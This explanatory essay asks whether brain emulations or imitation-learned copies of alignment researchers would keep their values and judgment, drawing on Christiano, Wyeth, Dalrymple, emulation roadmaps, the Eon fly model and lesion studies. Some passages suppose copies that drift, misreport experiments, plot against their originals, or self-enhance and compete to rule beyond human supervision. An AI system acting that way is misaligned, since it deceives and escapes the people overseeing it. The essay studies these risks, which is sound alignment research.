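# Would emulated human researchers keep their values and judgment?

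## What are emulated and imitated researchers, and why would anyone trust them?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in ways that are good for people. The computer scientist Conitzer defines it more narrowly, as directing an AI toward actions that favour us where it would not take them by default. Conitzer treats the emulation of human brains as a separate direction that belongs to alignment only in a broad sense. Some proposals combine the two and would hand alignment research, or even the choice of an AI's goals, to copies of people whom others already trust. These proposals are attractive largely because AI may become dangerous before researchers know how to control it, and a researcher who exists as software could work much faster than a living one.

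There are two ways to make such a copy. One is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular brain and build a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Suppose a researcher has spent ten years finding flaws in safety proposals. A laboratory preserves her brain at death, slices it, images the cells and the connections between them, and starts a simulation. If the method works, the emulated researcher remembers the old proposals and can look for flaws in new ones.

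Imitation learning starts from behaviour instead. Developers collect what the same woman wrote and did in many situations (reviews, emails, code, recorded conversations) and train a model to produce what she would have produced. Nothing inside this imitated researcher needs to resemble a brain. Crude attempts already exist. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 essay by the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth, described a group that makes "sideloads" by giving a language model a very long prompt about a person. The commenter had also published a personal "mindfile" for anyone to experiment with. Wyeth answered that a model prompted this way would probably not behave like the person in new situations.

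The original is the biological person behind either kind of copy, and the copying has to preserve that person's values and judgment. Values are what a person cares about and would act to bring about, including moral commitments. Judgment is the ability to weigh evidence and arguments well, which includes knowing when one may be wrong. A copy can keep one and lose the other. A copy that still wants to prevent a catastrophe but no longer notices the gap in a proof will approve an unsafe system in good faith. Another may notice the gap but keep quiet because it no longer cares about preventing a catastrophe.

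### What the proposals require of the person

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) uses a modelled person to specify an AI's goal. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that would identify good values, instead of a list of them. Christiano's procedure starts from a long record of what one person has produced. A formal definition picks out the program most likely to have generated that record, under a rule that gives shorter programs more weight, and this program should behave much as the person does. The definition then places the modelled person in a hypothetical setting with powerful computers and ample time to think, and the AI takes as its goal whatever the person settles on. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can reason about what the person would conclude, as people make educated guesses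 about what they will think tomorrow.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause terrible outcomes. Meeting even that bar requires an unusual person, who must keep caring about the outside world through a deliberation that one critic put at 500 subjective years, and who must catch their own mistakes, because the AI will adopt whatever answer they reach.

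That critic objected in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* (2012) that the scheme skips the hard part, which is explaining how people form their values and how they would revise them on reflection. Written as a program, the plan would just make a causal model of a researcher and then ask the model to solve the problem. A defender replied that the remaining difficulties looked solvable with clever tricks, but conceded that one of them was how to separate the human from the rest of the world in the record. The critic was mainly worried about wasted effort, but the objection also matters for trust, because if nothing else in the plan contains any knowledge of good values, its safety depends entirely on the modelled person.

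By 2023 the idea had become an engineering project. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a dialogue from that year about a plan by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, to scan and emulate human brains. The microscopes alone would cost more than $100 billion. Dalrymple discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation. The dialogue's organiser said the usual options are to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive, and that uploading would add a third, running the same researchers faster.

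An emulated researcher must read, argue with colleagues, master subjects that did not exist when the original brain was scanned, and change its mind for good reasons. Dalrymple himself said in the discussion that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He had earlier compared such an upload to H.M., a patient who could no longer form lasting new memories after brain surgery. Readers disagreed about how much such a copy could do. One imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the emulation would still do well. Another replied that most of the relevant learning had happened in the months of practice beforehand. On this view, an emulation of the physicist Ed Witten that could not learn would know a lot of string theory but could not write the next groundbreaking paper.

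Dalrymple left the question open. He thought much depended on whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces and solving each with a short stretch of thought, a hypothesis called "factored cognition". He was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he doubted that even emulations with working memories would save the world.

Wyeth's essay combines imitation and emulation. He would train a model to imitate one person, using recordings from that person's brain, until the model is in effect an emulation. The copy would then act on that person's behalf. Wyeth imagines emulations speeding up alignment research perhaps a hundredfold if the world pauses more dangerous kinds of AI research. Without a pause, they would also have to improve their own minds, which he expects to be very hard. The plan depends on the copy having good sense and being loyal to the person it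 was copied from, and without a pause that loyalty would have to survive the changes the copy makes to itself.

In a comment he also described a much less demanding use, which is to run the emulation for only twenty seconds to predict which steps in their reasoning the original person will soon regret. The copy has hardly any time to change in twenty seconds. The burden on the person grows with the length of the run and with the power that others give to the result, and Christiano's hypothetical deliberation is an extreme case of both.

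### The argument for trusting a copy

Behind all these plans is a short argument:

1. The original is trustworthy: their values are good and their judgment is sound.
2. The copy is like the original in values and judgment.
3. Therefore the copy is trustworthy.

The appeal of emulation is clearest when it is compared with an AI system that has no human original. In the 2023 dialogue, the participants considered training a large model to predict a brain's activity instead of emulating the brain. Thiergart worried that such a model might match a human's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and that it would behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant said that a sufficiently complete scan captures the physical structure that produces the thinking, so predictions from it are deductions, whereas a model trained on examples has to extrapolate in ways that depend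 on the biases of the learning method. Another argument for emulation was that people know roughly how human minds work and what it looks like when something is seriously wrong with one. That knowledge would carry over to an emulation, so long as it was human-like and not merely "humanish".

Premise 2 therefore starts out better supported for an emulation than for an imitation, if the scan captures everything that matters. But neither premise covers time or circumstances. People come to trust a colleague over years of ordinary life, while the copy may work for much longer than that, in conditions no human has lived in.

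The worry is that a copy will drift, meaning its values or judgment will move further from the original's than the original would have endorsed. Drift has four sources, and they do not all threaten the same premise.

Errors in the copy make premise 2 false from the start, and their effects can spread as one decision leads to the next. *Human Minds are Fragile*, written against Christiano's proposal, lists small physical changes that greatly alter a person: magnetic interference with the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear; a small dose of LSD; and the loss of part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, after which a person's moral choices become coldly utilitarian. The list is exaggerated for effect, and it concerns disturbances to living brains, not mistakes in a model. Still, given these examples, it is hard to assume that a nearly correct brain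 will have nearly correct values. One reply is that fragility also helps the modeller, because if a slightly wrong model behaves very differently from the person, a modest amount of data will be enough to reveal the error. This works only for errors that show in everyday behaviour, so it would miss one that shows only when the copy faces a bribe or a decision about millions of lives.

A copy can also start out accurate and go wrong later because it learns by the wrong rules. Brains change their connections as they learn, and an emulation has to change its connections in the same way. Suppose the simulation strengthens them a little too readily after a success. The emulated researcher would at first answer every question as the original would, but after a year might be unable to give up whichever theory worked first. Premise 2 would then be true at the start but false later. Leaving learning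 out of the simulation removes this danger but brings back the problem of H.M.

Even an exact copy of a person can go wrong in strange conditions. Wyeth accepts that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, and that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original. The copy could still be accurate in both cases, since the original might well have broken in the same way. Premise 1 fails instead, because it held for a person with friends, sleep and a body, and nobody had tested that person's character without them. One reader of the 2023 dialogue expected uploads to wake in a deeply impoverished sensory environment, and argued that keeping one sane would take at least the illusion of a body and of a comprehensible, stimulating world. For an imitated researcher, the same conditions also threaten premise 2, because the imitation's training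 covers situations the person met, and outside them it may do things the person never would.

An emulation's values could also change the way any person's do, even if the copy is accurate and its surroundings are normal. A commenter told Wyeth that their own values had shifted over ten years and that a faster copy would diverge sooner. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter attributed about 70 percent of this apparent endorsement to tautology, since everyone values what they now value, and another 20 percent to justification after the fact, leaving only 10 percent as real agreement between the earlier self and the later one. The commenter thought a future self might be horrifying after several hundred years. Wyeth insisted that his own past self would approve of him, and pointed out that adults are much more stable than children.

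The percentages are guesses, but the exchange shows that the definition of drift depends on who endorses the new values. A copy that has changed for the worse will approve of its new values, so its approval counts for little. The original is a better judge, but may never have encountered the arguments that changed the copy's mind. Speed makes this problem urgent, because an emulation running at a hundred times human speed lives through ten years in about five weeks, which leaves the original little time to notice a change.

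Better scans and better neuroscience would address errors in the copy and incorrect learning rules. They would not address the other two sources, solitude and three hundred years of thinking, because an exact copy is as vulnerable to these as the original person.

### Would an emulation stay on its original's side?

Wyeth has given the most explicit account of what an emulation might owe its original. In what he calls an existence proof, he argues that it must be possible in principle for a more capable agent to be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, because a person could scan their own brain and run the copy faster. Wyeth believes that he and his emulation would both care about preventing human extinction, finding out whether P equals NP (a central open problem in computer science), and protecting his family and friends.

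Wyeth then separates two claims. The first, *weak upload sufficiency*, is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation became the most powerful agent in the world, and had a comfortable environment and secure hardware, it would protect the original, try to improve her life, and not want itself or any successor it built to kill her. Wyeth is confident of this claim, though he allows for exceptions, such as emulations run at extreme speeds that cause insanity. He says he has never seen a solid argument against it.

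*Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting purely as an agent of what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for its own welfare. Wyeth thinks this holds approximately for some people and not for others. It would hold for someone whose emulation was so sentimental about the original that it would serve as their "slave" in nearly all circumstances. Torture is a clear counterexample, which he hopes to keep to a very small share of possible outcomes.

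The strong claim faces an obstacle even before any drift begins. Some values are indexical, meaning they refer to the particular person who holds them. Wyeth, for example, wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, rather than have someone else solve them. In the mind of an exact copy, "I" means the copy. If the original wants to live in a certain house with a certain spouse, so does the emulation, and successful copying therefore makes them rivals. Wyeth believes that such values can often be re-centred on the emulation, but that this can fail when they are highly indexical. He also describes a possible conflict in which an original forces an emulation to work constantly for no reward, and the emulation plots to take back a life it regards as its own.

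Wyeth is much less sure about the long run. He expects that, without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation made by a single upload would drift away from its original's state of mind. It would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding her goals, let alone serve them. He suspects that alignment eventually breaks down under most conditions, so that strong sufficiency decays into weak sufficiency or perhaps something worse.

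The evidence for both claims is thin, since it consists largely of one person's predictions about himself. The weak claim is still plausible, because most people feel some tenderness toward their younger selves, as Wyeth does toward the man he was ten or fifteen years ago. But the weak claim isn't enough to support the research plans. An emulation could wish its original a long and happy life and still misreport an experiment, or lose the ability to tell a good argument from an attractive one. Both of Wyeth's definitions concern care for one person and omit the emulation's judgment and its care for anyone else.

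### Are the originals trustworthy to begin with?

Roger Dearnaley (2023) argues in *3. Uploading* that uploads are not aligned with humanity because humans are not aligned with one another. Having human desires does not make someone serve other people's desires. Stalin had human desires, and human societies still need locks and police. A truly aligned agent would want nothing for itself except the means to go on helping, a standard that Dearnaley thinks even extremely good parents do not reach. Digital minds can also run faster, make backups and duplicate themselves, and that kind of power corrupts. Dearnaley concludes that uploading does not let people avoid the alignment problem, because they would first need an aligned AI to keep the uploads in check.

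This objection challenges premise 1, and no improvement in fidelity can answer it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* contains a milder version of it. Most humans will always have desires besides the intended goal, such as survival, status or sexuality, whereas developers who understood well enough how to instil goals could build an AI that pursued that goal more single-mindedly.

The way a project finds its originals could make matters worse. A reader of the 2023 dialogue argued that anyone who volunteers for a scan that destroys the brain is probably "deeply atypical" and may be a dangerous fanatic. Others pointed to astronauts, to the climbers who died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top, and to people already dying of cancer, who would have little to lose. The first reader replied that astronauts expect to come home, and that a project could only use volunteers able to contribute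 to the research, which narrows the choice further. People willing to die for a cause can still have excellent judgment, but the first originals would be an unusual sample, and the project would have to examine their characters carefully.

Good people can also be wrong. Another reader guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and "kill everyone" at the end. This reader was replying to someone who thought the same community could solve the problem in that time, if it has a solution. Neither offered much evidence. They disagree about the judgment of the original researchers, and a hundred years of faithful emulation would reproduce any weakness in it.

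Wyeth would guard against bad or mistaken originals by emulating many people, more than ten once the technology is well tested and perhaps everyone in time. Decent emulations could then band together and enforce norms against the others, as people do now. He would choose the first batches for philosophical competence. A commenter objected that people chosen this way would not represent humanity, and asked why the early emulations, once they had power, would upload anyone else. Wyeth conceded that he could not guarantee he would be among them, but said that if he were, he would try to bring in many more people and would not rule alone.

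He thinks badly chosen humans pose a much smaller danger than unaligned AI does at present, while Dearnaley thinks uploading is the more dangerous of the two. They disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. Dearnaley is thinking of uploads that enhance themselves and compete to rule. An emulated researcher who only writes papers for biological colleagues needs much less virtue, because someone can read the papers before anyone acts on them. That protection lasts only while the readers can keep up, and at a hundred times human speed each emulation would produce a century of work every year.

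## What do the plans for brain emulation copy, and how far have they got?

An emulated researcher can be like the original only if the scan captures whatever made the original think as she did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap whose terms the field still uses, describes a way to emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Engineers would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both were correct, the simulation should reproduce the brain's thinking, much as an accurate simulation of every gear in a clock would keep time even if the programmer had never seen a clock.

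### From a preserved brain to a running program

The process destroys the brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals, then cut the tissue into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image each section finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

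To run a connectome as a simulation, modellers need a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. They also need each synapse's strength, its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the next cell) and, if the emulation is to learn, a rule for how the strength changes. They have to infer all this from the shapes of the cells, from molecules they have labelled, or from recordings of living neurons. A computer can then advance the whole network in tiny time steps, while a real or simulated body and environment supply input and receive output. An emulation of the researcher who spent ten years finding flaws in safety proposals will keep what she learned only if that learning survives the fixing of her brain tissue and shows up in the data, and the modellers read it correctly.

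Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. They describe a system as having a state, an update rule that determines the next state from the current state and the inputs, and an output that depends on the current state. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states.

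Brains probably fail the strict version of this test. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the outputs have nothing in common. The roadmap therefore suggests a weaker standard, which requires that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated researcher who met this standard would do only things the original might have done, though she would not make the same remarks on the same day.

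Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model is in effect a small imitated researcher. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

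### How much detail would a person need?

No practical computer could simulate every atom in a brain, so an emulation has to stop at some level of detail and summarise everything below it. That works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its larger-scale behaviour does not depend on the exact details at smaller scales. Computers have this property. A program's logic does not depend on the precise current in each transistor, which is why one computer can emulate another bit by bit. Turbulent fluids lack it, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too. Whether brains have it is an open question, since experimenters can sway a sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron.

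The roadmap ranks eleven levels of emulation, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the memory and the processing speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), needed to emulate a human brain at each level. The last column shows when $1 million would first buy that speed. The earlier year is based on the supercomputer trend continuing, and the later year on the slower trend for ordinary computers.

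| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOPS) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules, as in classic AI | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, with their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
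| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where the complexes sit inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |
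| 11 | Quantum interactions | unknown | unknown | unknown |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that emulation would need detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. Fiala argued that nothing coarser than level 4 could capture what is specific to one person's brain. He also thought that ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of synapses would probably make level 6 necessary. Others wanted at least level 5 for individual traits. Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the processing demand by ten million, an increase equal to 25 to 45 years of progress in computing.

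The roadmap's standard of success is looser than what the research plans require. An "individual brain emulation" must keep most of the original's memories and skills, and its activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. A copy of our researcher that had lost her scruples could meet that standard, because it would still resemble her more than anyone else. Sandberg and Bostrom also list a stricter criterion, that the emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job, and at the extreme can pass for the original among people who know her. They set it aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

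### Fast thought and slow chemistry

Dalrymple's plan depends on his argument, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, that a scan can leave out gene regulation, the cell's internal scaffolding and much else. People react quickly, so each neuron involved must respond more quickly still. In that time a chemical can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but no farther, so everything else that happens during a fast thought must be electrical. Electrical signalling needs a difference in voltage, and in brain tissue such differences exist only across membranes. All of the processing must therefore take place in membranes and synapses.

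Dalrymple accepts this reasoning but objects to the common further assumption that the shapes and connections of the membranes are enough. Proteins embedded in the membranes turn chemical signals into electrical ones, start and stop the neuron's impulses, and release the next chemical signal, so he says that membranes are not made of uniform "membraneium". He would bet that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins process information differently, and a scan would have to measure how densely each kind is packed at each place. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has proposed that a few hundred cell types, all recognisable from their shape, would cover the differences. Dalrymple doubts this because he thinks much of what a person remembers lies in the relative densities of receptors at synapses. If he is right, two synapses could look identical under an electron microscope and hold different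 memories.

Measuring the proteins is hard because microscopists mark them with fluorescent tags, and there are more proteins than distinguishable colours. Microscopists could repeatedly wash out one set of tags and apply another, or build tags that combine several colours like a barcode. Dalrymple put the chance that membrane proteins would be a blocker at about 70 percent, and the chance that glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons and influence their signals, would be one at about 30 percent.

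One reader objected that the argument starts from thinking that takes three seconds, when most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on changes that are not electrical, such as the strengthening of synapses. A simulation of the electrical circuitry alone might then perform tasks that the brain had already "compiled into low-level code" but fail at anything that required thought.

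The objection limits the argument without refuting it. Slow chemistry cannot take part in a half-second reaction, but it can change how the membranes react an hour later. An emulation that runs for twenty seconds, as in Wyeth's most modest proposal, could treat the slow processes as fixed. One that spends a week on a proof would have to simulate them, and the speed of thought is no evidence that they are simple.

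### Does a preserved brain still hold what its owner learned?

All these plans assume that memories last in the brain's physical structure after its activity has stopped. There is good evidence that some do. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point to surgical patients who keep their long-term memories after being cooled until all brain activity stops. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if given around the time of learning, but don't affect recall if given six or more days later. It is less clear which structures store memories. When brain tissue is cooled, the small spines on which many synapses sit vanish from some neurons, then return in the same places when the tissue warms, so the spines may not be the only record of what the brain has learned.

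The same researchers surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, including 33 specialists in the physical traces of memory. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. Yet a majority thought that a scan would have to measure more than the wiring to recover a memory, including the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which is close to Dalrymple's worry.

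Only 46 percent of respondents agreed that someone could, even in principle, read a specific memory (such as a password or the route through a maze) from a perfect static snapshot of a brain, and 32 percent disagreed. The median estimate was 41 percent for the chance that a brain preserved with the best existing method, chemical fixation followed by deep cooling, would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some memories, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median estimate was also about 40 percent for the chance that a preserved brain's structure could yield a successful emulation.

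Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the other neuroscientists responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The survey is still good evidence that neuroscientists have not settled the matter. A password is also much easier to copy from a brain than the ability to notice a gap in a proof.

### From worms to people

Zanichelli and colleagues say emulation requires three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and running the resulting model in a body or environment. The 2008 roadmap began with the scan. Their newer report gives recording equal weight because the wiring leaves many quantities undetermined. Modellers need recordings of living brains to set those quantities and to check the finished model. The table shows how far each capability has got in five animals, using figures from the report and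 neuron counts from its companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about ten complete connectomes | roughly half the neurons | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged several times, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain | single circuits, such as one that controls the eyes |
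| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | a female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands of neurons | whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex (0.2% of the brain) | up to a million neurons | patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex (0.00007%) | very small areas, in patients | human-scale runs with simplified neurons |

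In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal at once, and the most complete recordings run for minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still.

Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least that could count as an emulation. According to the website's summary, the emulation must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. The summary does not mention plasticity, the changes in connections and cells by which a brain learns. A frozen emulation, which runs the brain's activity but cannot learn, could therefore qualify. The report says meeting the minimum does not make a model faithful.

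Biologists published the first worm connectome, a complete map of 300 neurons, in 1986. The best worm models still reproduce only basic behaviours, because the map does not show how strongly each neuron affects the next or which chemical signals change its responses. Many different model settings can fit the same recordings, so the report recommends switching particular neurons on or off and watching what the others do.

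The difficulty is greater when the original is human. Microscopes can take years to scan fixed tissue, but brain activity has to be recorded while the brain is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. Their strategy is to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and to apply what they learn to larger brains. An emulated researcher built this way would have her own wiring, but her neurons would follow rules learned largely from other animals, and nobody would have a full recording of her living brain to check the emulation against.

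A project announced in November 2026 would instead train an AI model on brain imaging. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours a person, which is a lot by the standards of brain imaging. But the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the skull and cannot resolve individual neurons. In the roadmap's terms, the result would be a simulation. Among the plans for copying researchers, it most resembles Wyeth's proposal to train an imitator on brain recordings.

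### The fly in a simulated body

The nearest thing to a working emulation is that of a fruit fly. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* and other reports covered the announcement. Futurism reported the claim that the emulated brain's own circuits drove the body's behaviour.

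Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the connectome of an adult fly. Each model neuron is very simple. It adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The body, which other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly, has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean simulated dust from its antennae, walks on and eats.

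Part of this behaviour comes from the connectome. An earlier model without a body had already shown that activity in sugar-sensing neurons spreads through the wiring to the neurons that start feeding, and that dust on the antennae can trigger grooming in a similar way. But software controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The brain only steers them through a handful of output neurons, although a fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each stimulus excites the brain and how sharply a signal turns the body, and they call these choices "somewhat arbitrary". They call the visual system "decorative" because it is active but has little influence on what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. The company says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to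 recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

Modellers could replace some of the trained parts with real wiring. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a newer, 166,700-neuron map of a male fly's central nervous system that anyone can run at home. Unlike Eon's model, this map includes the nerve cord that connects the brain to the legs.

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington answered Eon's announcement with a parody. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's 302-neuron wiring to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust the software between the two. The fly walked, but worms have no legs, so its walking could not show that the model contained the brain of a walking animal.

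The parody differs from Eon's work because Eon took its feeding and grooming pathways from a fly's wiring and did not train them to produce a result. The preprint's reviewers agreed that Eon had overclaimed and complained that it had released no paper or code, but they also found faults in the parody. It included no test of whether a random network would do equally well. Worms also wriggle rhythmically, so the training may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits.

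One reviewer asked how the authors could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. Anyone who emulates a person will face the same question, because fluent conversation could come from trained software around the brain model, as the fly's steps did. In the 2023 dialogue, Sandberg raised a related concern that endlessly adjusting parameters might make a bad model fit very well. Dalrymple suggested testing the method on organoids, which are small lab-grown clumps of human neurons. Researchers could record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan alone predicts the recording.

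### Cost, speed and timing

The scan would be expensive even if researchers knew what to look for. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing and checking each neuron cost $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the price has to fall much further.

Dalrymple's figure for the microscopes starts from the volume of the human central nervous system, about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue elevenfold in each direction, to about 1.9 cubic metres, so that light microscopes can resolve its synapses. One microscope covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, or $120 billion at $200,000 each. If the size and shape of a synapse turned out to reveal its receptors, 300 X-ray beamlines at particle accelerators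 could scan the tissue instead for about $3 billion, but engineers would first have to make the method ten times faster.

Running the emulation would be costly too. The 2025 website estimates that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ FLOPS. A graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take between 12,500 and 37,500 of them. Updating every synapse at every step would take far more GPUs, but most synapses are idle at any moment, and a program that updates them only when a signal arrives could do the arithmetic on the GPUs already needed for memory. Renting 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour for one emulation.

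This hardware also limits the emulation to about five times human speed. The program has to advance the neurons by about a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and all the GPUs must finish a step and exchange signals before any of them can begin the next. Each of the 20,000 GPUs would handle some 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to update them. To run at human speed, the GPUs must complete each step within 100 microseconds. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds, which leaves a little time for communication, but at ten times they have only 10, which is too short for the update alone. At five times human speed, an hour of the emulated researcher's thought would cost $8,000.

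These figures assume present-day chips and neurons divided into about five electrical compartments. They would fall if a much simpler model preserved the person, and rise if the emulation had to track metabolites, which the roadmap estimates would take a million times more than 10¹⁹ FLOPS. On the central assumptions, early emulations would run far below the hundredfold speed-up that Wyeth imagines. The slower speed would make them less useful but easier to supervise, because an emulation running at five times human speed takes two years to live through ten years of experience.

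Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if level 5 is detailed enough. They extrapolated mainly from the price of computing. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median guesses of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human.

AI could bring those dates forward, though not equally at every step. Dalrymple expects it to help most with processing images, next with modelling the dynamics, and least with manufacturing and maintaining a vast array of microscopes. Some waiting is unavoidable, because neurons grown in a dish for experiments take one to three months to mature and preparing the tissue takes weeks. A careful project would also emulate mice first, because scanning destroys the brain, and if a human scan missed an important molecule, that information could not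 be recovered. Even with very capable AI, these steps would probably take a year or more. Unless AI development paused in the meantime, the emulated researchers would arrive after the systems they were supposed to make safe.

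## Which properties of a brain must be right for values to survive?

Any early emulation will contain errors, and its makers will have to decide which ones they can accept. Nobody can yet make a slightly wrong copy of a person and watch what it does. The nearest evidence comes from injuries, drugs and implanted electrodes, which change one region or chemical of a living brain and leave most of the rest alone. These cases give some idea of which faults change what people care about, but they are an imperfect guide to emulation errors because the patients are also ill and a living brain partly adapts to damage.

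### Damage behind the forehead

The best-studied injuries are to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) recounts the case of EVR, a man who had been prudent and responsible at home and at work. At 35, surgery for a brain tumour left his vmPFC damaged on both sides. Afterwards he lost work because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, and eventually had to move in with his parents. His long marriage also ended. Yet he scored normally or better on almost every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

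Psychologists had to invent less structured tests to find what was wrong with such patients. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with vmPFC damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. Even in simple choices, they may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but then choose Z over X, or keep choosing a food after eating their fill of it. The damage seems to make their preferences less consistent, which is worse for a researcher than having different ones.

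In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested whether the damage also changes moral judgment. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, and another 11 involved indirect harm, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The groups answered these 29 alike. In the remaining 21, someone had to do the harm directly, for instance by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The odds that a vmPFC patient would approve were 2.8 times those for a healthy person and 3.3 times those for the other patients.

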